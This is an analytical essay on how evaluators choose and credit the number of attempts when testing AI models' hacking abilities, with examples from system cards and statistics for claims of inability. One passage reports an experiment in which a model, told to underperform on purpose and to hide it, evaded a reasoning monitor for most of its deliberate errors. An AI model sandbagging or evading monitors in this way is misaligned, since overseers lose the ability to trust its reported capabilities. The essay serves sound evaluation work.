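| UK and US government institutes, on OpenAI's o1 (2024) | 10 | 40 percent |
| OpenAI, on o3 and o4-mini (2025) | 12, estimated from 16 | 46 percent |
| Anthropic, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 30 | 79 percent |

The same model would appear more than five times as likely to solve this task with 30 attempts as with three. The length of an attempt was studied less, and only two of the seven evaluations varied the number of rounds. InterCode allowed up to 10, and the two governments' institutes allowed up to 100.

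Evaluators sometimes make many attempts at a task but credit the attacker with only one. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on 35 of Zhang and colleagues' 40 Cybench tasks, it made 30 attempts at each task but reported pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. The repeats made that average more precise but did not count as extra tries. Claude Mythos Preview got only ten attempts per task. Opus 4.6 had already scored 100 percent, so there was little left to measure.

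OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's first model at the Critical level of cybersecurity, the highest on its scale. OpenAI retired its older CTF tasks and CVE-Bench because its models' scores had come too close to the maximum. The tests that replaced them credit attempts in different ways:

- On ExploitBench, each of the 41 flaws gets five attempts. If any of the five runs code of the attacker's choice, the model gets full marks for that flaw.
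- On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what compiled programs do without their source code, OpenAI reports both pass@1 and pass@4.
- On ExploitGym, OpenAI plots the success rate against the number of tokens the model writes, with a limit on tokens but none on time.

OpenAI follows ExploitBench's intended scoring by giving full marks for a single full success, but it does not explain why it allows five attempts there or four on SRE-Bench. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, allowing four attempts instead of one on SRE-Bench raised the share of tasks solved from 55.9 to 68.7 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and from 88.0 to 99.2 percent for Astra.

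Developers can also allow different numbers of attempts on the same benchmark. Anthropic reports the best result from three attempts at each ExploitBench flaw, while OpenAI reports the best of five. A flaw that a model exploits in 20 percent of its attempts has a 49 percent chance of counting as a success with three attempts and a 67 percent chance with five. The two companies' scores therefore depend partly on how many attempts each one allows.

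Few developers publish what the attempts cost. Irregular mentions two exceptions. Anthropic gave the average cost per CyberGym attempt for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI gave costs per success on Irregular's tasks for GPT-5.2. For Astra, OpenAI reports Irregular's estimate that a success costs about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming equal prices per token. Without the dollar figures, a reader cannot work out how many attempts an attacker could afford.

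OpenAI already plots how often its model resists jailbreaks from an attacker who has n attempts, and it counts a single harmful answer as a success for the attacker. The company could plot hacking success against the number of attempts in the same way.

McFadyen and colleagues, government researchers at AISI, recommend that evaluators publish results as a function of computing power, state the rules on submissions and feedback, and compare generations of models over the same range of budgets. They do not say how many attempts to credit.

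### Where developers still claim inability

OpenAI can no longer claim that its strongest model is unable to hack. A model reaches the Critical level if, without human help, it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such systems from a general instruction. In one test, Astra used up to 64 subagents and broke out of a browser's sandbox within 29 hours, without expert guidance. That copy of the browser lacked some usual protections, but Astra adapted the exploit to the official release in another 12 hours.

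Narrower claims about the hardest targets remain possible. OpenAI reports that Astra solved none of the seven tasks in Irregular's most difficult category. Even if those seven were a random sample, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 35 percent on such tasks. OpenAI's own experts, who used different targets, saw Astra break into hardened software. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound and notes that longer runs or a different scaffold could reveal more capability.

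Developers also make claims about less capable models. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document, reports that the model reached Google's alert threshold for hacking but not the Critical Capability Level above it. In the Claude Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic describes the model as significantly less capable at hacking than Claude Mythos 5 and sets its safeguards accordingly.

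Comparisons of models' hacking skill also depend on the budget. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's system card, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 with a budget of two hours but fell behind with six. An evaluator who stopped at two hours would have concluded that the models were nearly equal.

Claims that no model can do something may soon become outdated. Digital Watch noted in its report on AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 that no model had completed the "Cooling Tower" range. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview has since completed it and is, according to McFadyen and colleagues, the first model to solve both of AISI's ranges.

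Claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability are still common outside hacking. OpenAI places Astra below its High level for AI self-improvement and below its Critical level for biology. The number of attempts also matters for self-improvement, because researchers can often check a proposed fix by running it. Astra solved 78 percent of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which was below the company's threshold. If that score reflects one attempt per bug, a researcher who tested several of Astra's proposals for each bug would probably fix more.

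No number of attempts protects against a model that fails on purpose, because it could fail all of them. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of its deliberate errors. The monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it would underperform without being told to. But OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did.

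### Five rules for choosing the number

#### A customary number

The simplest rule is to credit the same number of attempts every time, say ten. This takes little work, and it makes results comparable across models and years as long as the length of an attempt also stays the same. Fixing the number in advance also removes a developer's temptation to pick a low one under commercial pressure. Goemans and colleagues warn that such pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks on which the model does badly.

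However, a customary number of attempts is not based on how many an attacker would make. A beginner may be unable to afford ten attempts at $300 each, but would make far more than ten at $1 each. Using a customary number works well for ranking models but gives little support to a claim that a model cannot carry out an attack.

#### Sampling until the curve flattens

Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators increase the number of attempts and rounds until the results stop improving, and show that they have stopped. Evaluators then don't have to guess how much money an attacker has. Showing that the results have stopped improving is useful in itself, because readers can see whether a test ended too early.

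The weakness is that a curve can flatten and then rise again. Imagine that a model always solves half the tasks in a suite and solves each of the others in 0.1 percent of its attempts:

| Attempts per task | Share of tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50.5 percent |
| 20 | 51.0 percent |
| 500 | 70 percent |
| 1,000 | 82 percent |

Doubling the attempts from 10 to 20 would add half a point, so an evaluator might reasonably stop there, even though doubling from 500 to 1,000 would add 12. A flat stretch therefore shows that the next few attempts would add little, which is reassuring only if the attacker cannot make many more.

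#### What a named attacker could afford

An evaluator can instead specify an attacker, estimate that attacker's budget and divide it by the price of an attempt to get the number of attempts to credit. Irregular argues for this kind of cutoff. Any threshold involves judgement, but one based on money reflects the resources of real attackers, unlike an arbitrary fixed number of rounds.

Lawmakers have considered something similar for modified models. Wei and colleagues point to California's SB 1047, a vetoed bill that would have covered models fine-tuned within a set limit of computing power. They also note that courts may expect developers to consider foreseeable changes to their models.

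The estimates are rough, though. The sums that Goemans and colleagues list run from $1,000 to $1 billion, so a developer who wants a favourable result can assume an attacker with little money. The price of an attempt also varies widely between models. gentic.news reports that 122 runs of ExploitBench with Mythos cost $36,428, or about $299 each, while 123 runs with GPT-5.5 cost $3,075, or $25 each. An attacker with $10,000 could make 33 attempts with Mythos and 400 with GPT-5.5. This rule therefore gives an expensive model a lower risk score, which is correct until the model's price falls.

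#### Any verified success

A fourth rule is to treat one confirmed success as proof of ability, however many attempts it took. This rule counts tasks that a model solves only occasionally, which an average success rate can obscure. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 27 percent on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long hacking tasks, but solved six of them at least once. An attacker with a private copy of those six targets could have kept only the successful attempts.

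Crediting a model with any task it solves at least once rewards evaluators for testing less, because further attempts can only turn failures into successes. Evaluators who adopt this rule therefore need a second rule that sets a minimum number of attempts. The first rule also treats a task solved once in five attempts the same as one solved once in 5,000. Irregular would weigh any success rate above zero against the attacker's budget.

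#### The whole curve

McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish results across the whole range of sampling budgets. Results at large budgets indicate what a well-funded attacker could do, and results at small budgets indicate how accessible the ability is to someone with little money. Readers can then look at the budgets that match the attackers they worry about.

A curve alone does not settle whether to release the model. A developer who has not committed to a number of attempts beforehand can pick the point on the curve that suits the conclusion they want. The curve also ends where the testing ended, usually well before an attacker with a large budget would stop.

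#### One task under all five rules

Suppose that a model solves a task in 0.2 percent of its attempts, at $10 per attempt. The five rules lead to very different conclusions:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Ten attempts by custom | 2 percent chance of success |
| Sampling until the curve flattens | The first 100 attempts probably all fail, so the curve looks flat at zero |
| A $1,000 attacker (100 attempts) | 18 percent chance of success |
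| A $10,000 attacker (1,000 attempts) | 86 percent chance of success |
| Any verified success | Able, if the evaluator keeps going long enough to see one |
| The whole curve | 2 percent at 10 attempts, 18 percent at 100, 86 percent at 1,000 |

For a claim of inability, the attacker's budget is the best starting point, because the claim is about what an attacker could do. Before testing, the evaluator can name the attacker and the budget, then convert the budget into a number of attempts. The evaluator can then publish the curve of success against attempts as far as the testing goes. A verified success refutes the claim that the model cannot do the task at all, and the remaining question is how much success costs. If the curve flattens early, the evaluator should look for faults in the test setup before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

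### Locks, fuzzers and lucky successes

A four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations. A model that guesses one at random in each attempt has a 63 percent chance of opening it within 10,000 attempts. Under the rule that any verified success counts, that model counts as able to open the lock, although a few lines of ordinary code that try every combination would do it faster and with certainty. With enough attempts, an evaluator could credit every model with anything that blind guessing can achieve.

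Security teams used fuzzers long before language models existed. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and records which ones crash it. If a model finds a crash after $5,000 of attempts, the evaluator needs to know what a fuzzer would have found for the same amount.

So the number of attempts matters less than what the same money buys without AI. Two imaginary goals show the difference:

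| Goal | Cost without AI | Cost with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Crash a little-tested image viewer | $50 with a fuzzer | $500 |
| Turn the crash into a working exploit | $20,000 for a hired expert | $2,000 |

The model adds nothing to the first goal, even if it succeeds often, but it makes the second ten times cheaper, even if most of its attempts fail. Google DeepMind takes a similar approach in its report on Gemini 3 Pro. It studied examples of high-impact attacks, estimated the cost of each step with experts' help, and considered how far AI could reduce those costs.

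The brute-force objection is strong for short codes and simple crashes but weak for exploits. A 20-byte input has about 10^48 possible values, and exploits are usually much longer, so blind guessing would practically never produce one. A fuzzer does better because it can build on inputs that reach new parts of the program, but it normally produces only a crash. If a model takes control of a program even once in a thousand attempts, chance is not a plausible explanation.

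The comparison also has to suit the attacker. A fuzzer costs little to run, but someone has to choose which part of the program to test, connect the fuzzer to it and sort through the crashes. The data analyst in Goemans and colleagues' example may be unable to do this but able to ask a model to do it. For a non-expert, the right baseline is what they can do with only internet search, as Goemans and colleagues suggest. A fuzzer is the right baseline for a professional.

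McFadyen and colleagues' rule of two successes in five attempts would discard a single success, although one may be all that an attacker needs. One success in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5 to 72 percent, so the evaluator should neither discard it nor assume that the task is easy. The evaluator can read the log to check whether the success is real, then run a fresh set of attempts, counted separately from the original set, to estimate how many attempts a success takes.

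Even a real success may not help an attacker. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra the description and patch of a flaw from 2023, and the model failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different published flaw, from 2024, and used that to run its own code. The same exploit would serve an attacker targeting that old version of the software, but it would fail on a version where the 2024 flaw had been patched.

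OpenAI suspects that such memories inflated Astra's score of 100 percent, so it built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. On that test, Astra scored 39 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5 percent, according to noze. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so memory may not explain the whole gap between 100 and 39 percent. The second test is still more relevant to claims about up-to-date software.

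### An attacker with $10,000

At $10 per attempt, about what AISI paid on average for its long runs, an attacker with $10,000 and a private copy of the target can make 1,000 attempts at a task that the model has never solved. To rule out a 10 percent chance that at least one of them succeeds, with 95 percent confidence, the evaluator needs about 28 failures for each attempt the attacker can make. That comes to about 28,000 failures, which would cost $280,000 for one task.

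More expensive attempts do not change the total. An ExploitBench run with Mythos cost $299. At that price, the attacker can make only 33 attempts and the evaluator needs 939 failures, which again cost about $280,000. Whatever the price, the evaluator has to spend about 28 times the attacker's budget on every unsolved task. That comes to $14 million for a suite with 50 unsolved tasks, or $28 million for a single task if the attacker is a state with $1 million to spend.

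Irregular argues that spending on evaluation should be in proportion to the damage an attack could do. By that standard, $280,000 might be reasonable for a task that closely resembles an attack on a water supply. Few evaluators could justify it for every task in a suite of competition problems. They can spend less and make a weaker claim:

| Failures without a success | Cost of the test | Attacker's budget that leaves less than a 10 percent chance | Lowest plausible average cost per success |
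|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | $290 | $10 (1 attempt) | $102 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $30 (3 attempts) | $339 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $350 (35 attempts) | $3,300 |
| 28,434 | $284,000 | $10,000 (1,000 attempts) | $95,000 |

An evaluator who matches the attacker's $10,000 budget and sees a thousand failures can therefore make a useful claim about an attacker with $350, but can say very little about one with $10,000, who might still have a 95 percent chance of success.

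If a live target allows only one attempt and the attacker has no copy to practise on, 29 failures are enough to rule out a 10 percent chance of success. This costs $290, almost a thousand times less than for the resettable target, so an evaluator has a strong incentive to assume that the target is live.

That assumption fails if the attacker can rehearse on a copy of the system. Suppose half of the exploits that work on the copy also work on the real system. To keep the attacker's chance of success on the first live attempt below 10 percent, the evaluator has to show that the chance of finding an exploit on the copy is below 20 percent. If the attacker can rehearse 1,000 times, that takes about 13,400 test attempts without a success and costs $134,000. The evaluator therefore needs evidence that nobody could build a useful copy before relying on the assumption.

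The figures also assume that the model tried and failed in every attempt recorded as a failure. A refusal or a crashed grader shows nothing about ability. In its biology tests, OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. Evaluators of hacking ability could do the same, or remove the refusals and repeat those attempts with a version of the model that does not refuse.

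Irregular asks evaluators to state how much they spent before they called a task unsolved, since giving up after $2 means far less than giving up after $10,000. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the claims in their template are either true or false, while developers will in practice have varying degrees of confidence, and they suggest attaching probabilities. An evaluator with a thousand failures could follow both suggestions and write:

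"The model failed in all 1,000 attempts at this task, at a total cost of $10,000, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt and no safeguards. If the attempts were independent and attackers have no better agent than ours, we are 95 percent confident that an attacker who spends $350 has less than a 10 percent chance of success."

This claim is much weaker than "the model cannot do this task", but a reader can check it and compare it with the attacker they have in mind. The developer also has to keep it up to date. If the price of an attempt falls by two thirds, the same 35 attempts cost about $117, and the developer should publish the lower figure.
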